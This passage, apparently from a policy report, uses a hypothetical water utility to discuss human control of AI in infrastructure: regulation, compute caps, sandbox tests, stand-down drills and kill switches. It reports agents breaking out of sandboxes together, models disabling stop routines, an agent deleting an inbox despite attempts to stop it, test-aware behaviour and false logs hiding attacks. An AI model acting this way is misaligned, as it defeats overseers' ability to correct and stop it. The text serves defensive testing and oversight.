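Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions open to it and the goal, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. The model had to put the steps in order, and the researchers then checked whether the plan would have worked in the simulation. The success rates varied widely:

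| Models | Share of plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign model with freely available weights | 36.2% |
| Best US model with freely available weights | 5.2% |

Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the model didn't have. The study therefore doesn't show that a model could find a real plant, break in and carry out its plan. Frenos also has protection to sell, and because it didn't name the models it tested, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The software it used to guide the models was fairly simple, though, so better software might have raised the scores.

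As far as the published accounts show, none of these tests included an independent safety system like the utility's float switch, so they don't measure how much one would help, but they do show what it has to withstand. A tank at 3.0 metres gives the operators 50 minutes to react, which is longer than an intrusion of 16 minutes, but their screen may wrongly show a steady depth of 3.0 metres the whole time. The float switch doesn't depend on the screen, the network or anybody's attention. The utility should install it at all eight tanks before it lets any AI schedule the pumps, and test it regularly by lifting the float.

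## Rules that reserve decisions to people

The utility can adopt all the measures described so far voluntarily, but few laws require it to. The European Union has adopted detailed rules on human oversight of AI in infrastructure, but they don't apply until December 2027. US guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. Courts can't enforce the American and Chinese statements on military AI, and schemes to limit general systems but not narrow ones are still proposals.

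### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, these include safety components that help to run water, energy and heating supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. A system that a water company uses falls into this category only if it is a safety component.

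The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, clarified what this means:

- A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- A system that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends unrelated to safety is not a safety component.
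- If a system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component even if its purpose is optimisation.

The utility bought the pump model to save electricity. Because that is optimisation, whether the model is high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. If its settings go straight to the pumps and nothing else protects the tanks, a bad schedule could leave a district without water for drinking or firefighting, and the model would probably be high-risk. If independent switches and a fallback controller keep every tank within its limits, the utility could argue that a failure only wastes electricity. Good physical protection might therefore also reduce the utility's legal duties, though a regulator could reasonably ask for proof that the switches work.

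Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update for Energy*, which describes the political agreement of May 2026, classifies most operational AI in energy management and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The final text supports a narrower reading, because much of that AI only optimises.

The office assistant is outside the high-risk category as long as it does paperwork, but that could change if it took over the pump schedule. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But the Omnibus exempts a supplier that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and the maker of a general assistant can easily put that in its terms. The utility could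 therefore end up with a provider's duties for a model it cannot inspect.

### The human oversight duty and its dates

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

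The Act requires that an operator be able to follow what the model is doing and intervene, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each pump setting. The utility could therefore apply the model's schedules automatically. The Act can't ensure that the operator notices a bad schedule.

The Omnibus postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in infrastructure | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
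| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

A private utility that installed a high-risk pump model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. This gives utilities a reason to buy early and avoid major updates. The supplier might also dispute whether replacing a narrow model with a general one is a "significant change", even though the utility would want a new assessment at that point.

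Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, though under the Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. European water and energy suppliers also have duties under general cybersecurity law, whether or not they use AI.

### Sector rules and voluntary guidance in the United States

American sector rules mostly concern the security of a plant's computers, whatever software they run. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow standards that include controls on electronic access to important control systems. An AI system that connects to those systems must pass the same controls as any other program. Water suppliers that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including their computers, every five years and prepare an emergency plan. They largely decide for themselves what to do about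 the risks they find.

The advice on AI is more specific but optional. It includes guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 and NIST's risk management framework. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* recommends aligning with the NIST framework and with one from the Department of Homeland Security that divides responsibilities for AI among the organisations involved. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* offers a way to decide which protections matter most, in case Congress chooses to regulate.

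Operators in the EU will have to determine whether an AI system's failure could hurt someone, while operators in the United States have to determine which security rules cover the computers the system interacts with. An advantage of the American approach is that it covers an AI office assistant connected to a protected control system, even though nobody intended the assistant as a safety component. But these security rules can't prevent an operator from approving whatever the assistant recommends.

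Congress may change this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They add that nobody yet knows what form any federal action will take, and that states may move faster.

### Carnegie's case for acting early

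*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, argues that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. It advises federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies to apply established practices for introducing risky technology. The aim is resilience, meaning that essential services should withstand failures and recover from them.

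Pendleton and colleagues emphasize timing most. Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They expect AI to follow the same pattern with higher stakes. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene or reverse course, and corrections will become much more expensive. They also point out that AI depends on utilities in turn, because its data centres need electricity and water.

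The comparison with the internet is an analogy, but the hypothetical utility shows how going back could become harder. Today it could return to its old pumping rule within minutes. If it lets the operators who know that rule leave and removes the old controllers, going back might take months.

### Who may decide to use nuclear weapons

Governments' most explicit promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 sets a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards listed in the section include the workings of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human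 actions".

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the section as enacted and gives its title as a "Sense of Congress". A "Sense of Congress" states what Congress believes policy should be, and the quoted passage contains no penalty. According to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves final authorisation to people. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section, so it has reason to present the result favourably. A person making the final decision could still base it on an early-warning system's mistake. In the false alarm of 1980, for example, computers wrongly reported an attack.

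A Senate bill would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It would also require appropriate human judgment and supervision when autonomous weapons use lethal force.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, without inspections or an agreed definition of control.

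In September 2026, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. As far as the published accounts show, they have said nothing in 2026 specifically about nuclear launch decisions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing these steps in nearly the same words, except that the US government calls the technology "super intelligence".

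Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency said more generally that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

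The November understanding is broader than the 2024 statement, because it concerns all military decisions, but less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

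Requiring people to be "involved" is also a weak rule, because a commander who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. The utility has the same problem when its operators approve schedules without reading them, though they usually have more time than commanders do.

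### Compute caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre wants laws that stop the most capable general systems and leave tools largely unrestricted. He would start by capping computation, or "compute", which is measured in single arithmetic operations called FLOP. He proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. A computer running at that speed would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the training cap.

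*Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, explains how to count computation. A model's total includes the computation used to produce its training data. If the model learns from text that another model wrote, the computation used to train that other model counts too. The count does not extend back past material that a person has significantly changed.

In the appendix's example of how to introduce the caps, the US government first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters of AI chips need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then set up an international agency, which can lower the caps if algorithms improve or raise them if developers can prove that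 their systems are safe.

Aguirre's second proposal would make developers and operators strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so a victim would not need to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Ordinary liability would still apply to systems that qualify for a "safe harbour", for example because they are weak, narrow, passive, provably safe or trained with at most a tenth of the compute that the cap allows.

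He also proposes tiers of regulation, which depend on how many of the three properties are strong:

| Tier | System | Before it may operate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Depends on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is bounded, and a permanent off-switch |
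| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. To keep developers well short of that level, it would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose developers can't show what limits their abilities. It would require a licence for large training runs.

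### Classifying the pump model and the office assistant

Suppose the pump model has a million parameters and its supplier trained it on ten million examples. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per example, so the total is

6 × 10⁶ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹³ FLOP,

which is about 17 trillion times below Aguirre's cap. The model would also qualify for the safe harbour for narrow systems, because it has one fixed task. If a bad schedule flooded a neighbour's warehouse, the neighbour would have to prove that somebody had been careless.

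The tiers could place a pump scheduler under stricter rules than a language model with a much wider range of uses. Keep the Future Human counts intelligence as strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which a good pump scheduler may well do. That would put the scheduler in RT-1. If the utility applies its settings automatically, its autonomy may count as strong too, which would move it up to RT-2. GPT-4, which the appendix treats as strong only in generality, would stay in RT-1. There is some reason to be stricter with the scheduler, since it controls real pumps, but the tiers are based on the number of strong properties and don't account for how much harm each system could do.

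The office assistant is general and can carry out long tasks by itself. If it uses a recent frontier model, it probably matches experts at many of those tasks. It would then belong in RT-3, and its developer would face strict liability. The liability proposal covers harm from a model's outputs and actions, so it would still apply if the assistant caused the flood through the pump model. The developer might respond by forbidding customers to connect the assistant to machinery.

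Under *A Narrow Path*, the pump model's supplier could easily show what limits the model's abilities, because the model can only return 192 numbers. The assistant's developer would have to show that the assistant can't break out of its environment. After the incidents of 2026, that would be difficult for the most capable models.

| Scheme | Pump model | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety | Not high-risk while it does paperwork |
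| Aguirre's caps | Far below them | Prohibited if it exceeds either cap |
| Aguirre's liability | Ordinary | Strict |
| Aguirre's tiers | RT-1, or RT-2 if it acts automatically | RT-3 if it is below the caps |
| *A Narrow Path* | Permitted | Possibly refused |

### Can a law define a narrow system?

Critics can object that there is no natural boundary between narrow and general AI. A model that schedules pumps is narrow, but one that also schedules staff and repairs is harder to classify. A supplier could also put a general model behind an interface that only returns pump settings and call the product narrow.

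The AI Act defines general-purpose models but not narrow AI. A general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the supplier sells it. A supplier therefore can't make a general model narrow by repackaging it. The Omnibus also separates the two kinds in its codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. One group of codes covers machine learning, excluding general-purpose and generative AI, and another covers systems built on general-purpose models. These codes only determine which assessors may examine a system, but they show that regulators already have to make the distinction.

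Aguirre's safe harbour covers AI that its developer designed and trained for "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks". "Quite limited" leaves much to a regulator's judgment. He would reply that the developer has to show that the system qualifies, and an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve the case. Law often handles vague terms this way, and the pump model is an easy case. A general model pruned for a single job would be much harder to judge, because current tests can't reliably show that its other skills are gone. A cautious law would treat it as general until someone produced evidence that they were.

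### Is compute a good measure?

Compute is an attractive measure because regulators can count it and only a few companies make the necessary chips, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after four years a developer could use 10²⁷ FLOP to achieve what would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁸ at the start. Aguirre's agency could lower the cap, but it would have to act quickly. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) warns that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

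The count can also be too high. Suppose the pump model's supplier uses a language model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate demand histories. Under Aguirre's accounting, all of that compute counts toward the tiny pump model's total unless a person significantly changes the histories. The pump model would then exceed the compute limit for a safe harbour, which is at most 10²⁶ FLOP, though it could still qualify as narrow. Compute is more useful for limiting the largest systems than for telling narrow tools from general ones, and Aguirre's safe harbours and tiers reduce the dependence on it.

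### Combining exempt tools

A company might also build a general system from parts that are each exempt. Aguirre's accounting partly covers this, because it adds up the compute of every network that contributes to an output. But 100 tools trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each total 10²⁶ FLOP, only a tenth of the cap. A ban on all such combinations would also rule out the transparent composites that Aguirre favours.

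Regulators would therefore have to classify the whole arrangement as well as each component. The AI Act does something similar for high-risk systems. Suppliers of AI models, tools and other components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. At the utility, a regulator would examine the assistant, the pump model and the program that connects them as one system. This is difficult because an engineer can create a new connection in an afternoon, long after the regulator has approved the parts.

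### Less careful competitors

The most political objection to strict limits is that they would hold back careful developers while others went ahead. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Foreign Policy* that the United States should try to win the AI race until it can trust China, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump’s Axis of Ignorance*. The Trump administration also opposes international regulation that would restrain AI.

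Aguirre replies that a country can't win this race in the way it hopes, because a general system beyond human control would take power from whoever built it. His plan also allows for distrust between countries, since the United States could lift its pause if others refused to join, and the chips would report how much computing they do. The reply is persuasive only if that reporting works and governments can't hide large numbers of chips. The understanding reached in Shenzhen has no published means of verification, so it offers little basis for further agreement yet.

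The objection is weaker for water utilities, which seldom have competitors, so a government could require human oversight there without waiting for an international agreement. The government would still have to consider that small utilities may not be able to afford the audits that a large supplier can.

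## Testing the separation and being able to stop the system

Whichever rules apply to it, the water utility needs evidence that its gateway, accounts and switches work as the engineers intended. Five tests can supply most of that evidence. They are ordered from the cheapest to the most disruptive, and the utility should fix the problems each test finds before starting the next. Otherwise it may pay a team of attackers to find a connection that an engineer could have found in an afternoon.

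### Checking that forbidden paths are closed

The utility's map shows 30 possible connections. An engineer tries to use every one that the design forbids, and every attempt should fail. The engineer uses the office assistant's account to try to log in to the pump model's computer, write to the schedule folder and reach the small computers at the tanks.

A scan that finds nothing may be broken. The engineer should therefore open one forbidden connection on purpose, check that the scan reports it, and close it again. Repeating the scan during the nightly backup and during updates is also worthwhile, because staff often open temporary connections for these jobs.

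The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests a quick test of whether an organisation knows its own accounts. Someone picks a random service account (one that a program uses) and times how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. If the utility needs two days to find out, its map is probably out of date.

### An independent attack from the assistant's side

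The first test covers only the paths somebody thought of. In the second test, people who neither designed the system nor work for its supplier try to reach the pump model, starting with everything the assistant has, including its account, tools and mail. Like the attackers in the helicopter test, they should also get the code and documentation. They may use a frontier model.

They work on a copy of the network with simulated tanks and no internet connection. Several incidents of 2026 began in test environments that were less isolated than the testers believed, so the first test applies to this copy too. The goal should be a physical outcome, such as raising the level in a simulated tank above 4.5 metres. The team also records how far each attempt got, because if only the last barrier stopped it, the others may be weak.

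This exercise measures what someone could do with the assistant's access, not what the assistant itself tends to do. To test the assistant's own behaviour, Eurasia Review recommends setting tasks that a system can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and failing any system that finishes one through an unauthorised workaround. A tester might ask the assistant to correct an error in tomorrow's approved schedule, which it has no right to change. The assistant should report that it can't. If it asks the supplier for a password instead, it fails, even if the corrected schedule would have been better.

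### Testing several agents together

OpenAI's agents each had a sandbox, and they got out by cooperating. Any k agents form k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might pass messages, so a utility with five agents has 10 pairs, while 1,200 agents form 719,400. Nobody can test that many separately, so testers have to run the whole group at once.

Testers can look for a hidden channel by giving an agent in the office a random 20-digit number, asking another agent on the pump side to find it out, and telling both to cooperate. If the second agent gets the number, a channel exists, because the chance of guessing it is one in 10²⁰. The pump model can't do this task, so a language model replaces it on the copy of the network.

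The testers should block the gateway while they do this, because the test is meant to find unknown channels, such as a shared log file or a download server. The gateway is already known and measured, and the two agents could use it to pass the number. A 20-digit number takes about 67 bits, which they could send as four false maintenance closures of about 18 bits each.

### Revoking all authority

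The Homeland Security News Wire article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (November 2026) proposes that organisations give agents no access to their systems until the agents have passed a "stand-down drill". In the drill, the organisation must order its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then check that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything.

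The proposal rests on how developers build agents, which consist of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. An order to stop does little if it reaches only the model and the harness still lets the model act. The America First Policy Institute recounts how an agent began deleting the entire inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Many attempts to stop it failed, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) also mentions experiments in which some models altered or disabled a stopping routine to finish their task.

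Stopping an agent may not stop actions it has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment. The article also reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August guidance that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models. At the utility, the assistant might have queued a midday restart of the pump model before anyone stopped the assistant.

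A drill at the utility could go like this:

1. The assistant and any agents it has started work on a harmless task that uses every system they may reach. One job waits in a queue for the next morning.
2. At a time the staff don't know in advance, a supervisor tells the operator on duty to stop everything.
3. The operator cancels the agents' credentials, ends their processes, blocks their network connection and empties the queues.
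4. An engineer tries the cancelled credentials, including sessions that were already open, since some of these survive a change of password.
5. For the next 24 hours, the engineer reads the records of the mail server, the shared drive and the gateway. The assistant's own account of what it did doesn't count as evidence.

Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, advises organisations to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity, which makes the third step much easier. If the assistant shares a clerk's login, the operator has to lock out the clerk as well. The SANS Institute also asks how long it would take to replace every credential, and when anyone last actually did it.

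The drill also has a time limit. Eurasia Review breaks the response into four parts, and together they must take less time than the harm does:

detecting + deciding + delivering the order + confirming its effect < time until harm.

Suppose the utility needs 10, 15, 5 and 10 minutes. The total of 40 minutes is fast enough for a tank at 3.0 metres, which allows 50, but not for one at 4.2 metres, which allows 10. An average can hide a slow drill. If nine drills take 20 minutes and a tenth takes 110, the average is 29 minutes, even though a delay of 110 minutes would have flooded the site.

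Detection may well take longest. When agents misbehaved in the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, but the agents had taken their first unsanctioned actions three days earlier. Deciding to stop an agent can also be slow. Goryachev writes that security leaders most often ask who may turn off an agent that goes wrong at 11 on a Saturday night, and how long that takes.

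A drill may also be inconclusive, for example because the mail server's records are missing. Eurasia Review calls control "unverified" in this case and would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running. The utility should reduce the assistant's permissions until the records are complete, though it need not conclude that the assistant is out of control.

### Running the plant without AI

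In the last test, the utility runs a practice day on the conventional pumping rule with the office assistant switched off as well as the pump model, so the test covers the whole utility. A supervisor checks that every tank stays within its limits. The utility should first run the test on a mild spring day, then repeat it in a hot week, when demand is highest.

Switching the assistant off may disrupt office work more than the pumps. If the assistant has been reading the maintenance notices for two years, perhaps nobody else knows which mailbox they arrive in. The test will reveal such dependencies while the utility can still switch the assistant back on.

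Another reason to practise is that an organisation can lose access to a hosted model without choosing to. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) notes that the provider may limit access, and that a bill before Congress would let the US government order such limits in an emergency. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models, so a shutdown would put more of their work at risk. A small utility, for example, could lose its assistant because of an incident at an unrelated company.

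### What a clean result proves

Suppose the independent team makes n attempts to get through a barrier and every one fails. If the true chance of success per attempt is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the barrier never fails in 300 trials, the utility can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. To claim 0.1%, it needs 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the engineers then repair the flaw, they should restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different barrier.

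These numbers are hard to reach for anything that people have to do by hand. At one stand-down drill a month, 300 drills would take 25 years. Ten drills without a failure are still compatible with a procedure that fails about one time in four. Drills are therefore more useful for finding mistakes than for showing that few remain.

A rate of 1% may also be less reassuring than it seems. An agent that can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and software can make 100 attempts in minutes.

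The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what will happen later. Sending the gateway the same bad message 300 times counts as one trial. More importantly, a capable general system chooses its attempts deliberately. If the gateway mishandles one message in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a system that reads the gateway's code may find that message and send nothing else, which would raise the failure rate to 100%. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Testing a system that isn't trying to evade them can't answer that question, however many trials are run.

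A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose the assistant recognises 270 of 300 trials (90%) and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the other 30 as it would in ordinary work. Only those 30 trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every trial, the trials provide no evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

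The utility can make tests harder for the assistant to recognise by placing them in everyday work. For example, an engineer might leave a false password in an email and set an alarm that goes off if anyone uses it. The better defence is to rely less on the assistant's behaviour and more on access permissions. If the assistant's account can't write to the schedule folder, that limit holds whether or not the assistant suspects a test.

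### When two barriers fail together

Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time, such as the tank switch and the float cut-off, fail together in 0.01% of cases if their failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each barrier, coincide by chance in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of cases. The total is

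0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%,

about eleven times as high as for independent barriers. A third barrier with the same weakness hardly helps, because it only reduces the total to 0.10%. The money would be better spent on removing the shared cause.

One likely shared cause of failure is a language model that wrote the code for both barriers. Suppose the utility has the office assistant write the programs for the schedule checker and the tank switch. This lets the general system shape the barriers meant to contain it. If the assistant uses a tank floor area of 600 square metres instead of 500, the schedule checker underestimates how fast the water rises. The switch has the same error, so it acts at 4.35 metres instead of 4.32, and the water can reach 4.53. If the assistant also wrote the tests, they use 600 as well, and both programs pass.

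People and equipment can also be shared causes of failure. One contractor may have installed both barriers with the same default password, or one manager may have the right to switch off both. A supplier may send updates for both on the same night, but the utility can install them a week apart.

Testing both barriers together is a poor way to find such causes. The engineers would need about 2,800 trials without a joint failure to support a rate of 0.11%. It is more practical to test each barrier with the other switched off and then search the map for anything both depend on.

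None of this arithmetic covers an adversary, who is a shared cause of failure. That point is central to a recent study of the most drastic way to stop an AI system.

### Why authorities could not quickly cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off power to a rogue AI system at short notice. Many people assume that someone could do this if everything else failed.

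They order the possible responses from the most precise to the crudest. The last column of the table shows how each response applies to the utility.

| Response | Who would act | Why it may fail | What the utility can do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the organisation using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely | Read the records of its own systems |
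| Cut network access and credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about | Cancel every credential it issued |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's computers | Stop the pump model, but not the assistant's model |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Switch off its own machines |
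| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough | Unplug its own internet connection |
| Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers abroad | Cut the power to its own pumps |

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware rather than a civilisational emergency, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins to extort money. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. The original developer has no control over the adapted version.

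If the companies involved don't shut the system down voluntarily, the realistic way to force them is through the courts, which takes time. Officials would also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous than those that could have trained the model.

Cutting a data centre's grid connection might do little to stop an AI system running there, because data centres have their own backup power. Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that faults on high-voltage lines in Virginia twice caused data centres to leave the grid together and switch automatically to backup supplies. About 70 did so in July 2024 and about 40 in February 2025.

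The early responses can fail because the developer is unwilling to act, is unable to act, the agent has compromised the developer's systems, or people don't agree in time that the danger is real. Colgan and colleagues argue that all four could happen together without bad luck, because a capable system could cause them all by deceiving or pressuring the people who would give the order.

Their analysis covers only US law and facilities, and it assumes that the agent can't quickly move elsewhere. They accept that shutting down an agent that can is unlikely to work. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, is more specific. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end access for all users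 and suspend particular accounts. These abilities would be of little use against a copy on somebody else's computers. Congress had not passed the bill by the autumn.

### Stopping at the tool and the plant

The utility can't order a data centre to shut down, but it only needs to keep eight tanks from overflowing. Goryachev observes that an organisation using somebody else's model has authority to stop it only within its own integration. It can cancel the agent's credentials and take it offline in its own network, but the model keeps running elsewhere. That is enough for the utility as long as nothing outside can command the pumps. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, similarly abandons the kill switch but still aims for containment.

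The utility should therefore keep the most important controls where it has both the legal right and the physical means to use them. An operator can stop the pump model because it runs on the utility's own computer. The operator can also unplug the cable between the office and the pump network, and cut the power to the pumps with a switch at each site. None of these steps requires the consent of the assistant's developer, a court or a power company.

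The Virginia events also suggest checking where the emergency switch is relative to any backup generator. Many pumping stations have one that starts when the power fails. If the switch is on the grid side of the generator, cutting the power will start the generator and the pumps will keep running. The switch has to be between the generator and the pump motors, and the utility should test it with the generator running.

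### What engineers can prove and what they can only test

Engineers can do better than 3/n when a component is simple enough. The tank switch reads a depth in whole millimetres, from 0 to 5,000. If its decision depends only on the latest reading, a computer can try all 5,001 possibilities in under a second. If it also uses the previous reading to detect impossible jumps, the roughly 25 million pairs are still manageable. Trying every case amounts to a proof that the decision rule is correct.

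The gateway is too complicated for that. A day's schedule for one site can take 101²⁴ forms, or about 10⁴⁸, and the gateway must also reject everything that isn't a schedule. But an engineer can use software to prove a statement about all messages at once:

if the gateway passes a message on, that message consists of exactly 24 whole numbers, each from 0 to 100.

The proof is based on the structure of the code rather than on examples, so it covers even a one-in-a-billion message that random tests would miss. An adversary can't find an exception by searching harder.

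An adversary can still look for a false assumption in the proofs. The proof about the gateway assumes that the computer executes the code correctly. The proof about the fallback controller depends on the valve's closing time, the greatest net inflow and an accurate depth reading, which only measurement can confirm. An engineer should time the valve every few months and compare the sensor with a measuring rod. Testing is still necessary, but the proofs reduce what needs testing from an unlimited set of messages to a short list of physical facts.

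It's hard even to state what to prove about a learned model. Nobody can define a good pump schedule exactly, since it depends on tomorrow's demand. Researchers can prove limited properties of small networks, for instance that a 1% change in the demand forecast never changes a setting by more than 5. With luck, the supplier could prove a similar property of the pump model, but the proof would not show that the forecast was right.

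Proving claims about a language model is harder still. The utility cannot prove that the assistant never obeys an instruction in a contractor's mail, because obeying an instruction has no mathematical definition and the proof would have to cover every mail that anyone could write. The evidence about the assistant's behaviour will come from tests, which have the limits of the 3/n bound when a system adapts. The utility should therefore arrange the plant so that the claim "no tank overflows" depends on the switch, the valve and the float, and not on anything that the assistant or the pump model has learned.

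### When to test again

Each test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. Eurasia Review would require a new assessment whenever the model changes, a tool is added, a permission is widened or the rules on what agents may delegate change. The assessment would have to take place before the system gets the additional authority. The utility needs different tests for different changes.

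Test results that depend on a model's behaviour don't apply to a new version. If the provider replaces the assistant's model, the old model's 300 clean trials don't count towards the new one, and the utility should repeat the forbidden-task trials, the group test and the stand-down drill. The proof about the gateway still holds because it doesn't depend on which model sends the messages. The independent attack is worth repeating if the new model is much better at breaking into computers.

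A new connection changes the map, so the engineer searches again for routes from the assistant and tries every forbidden path. If the connection gives two agents a shared resource, the engineer also repeats the search for hidden channels. Even a shared printer requires this search if both agents can write to its memory.

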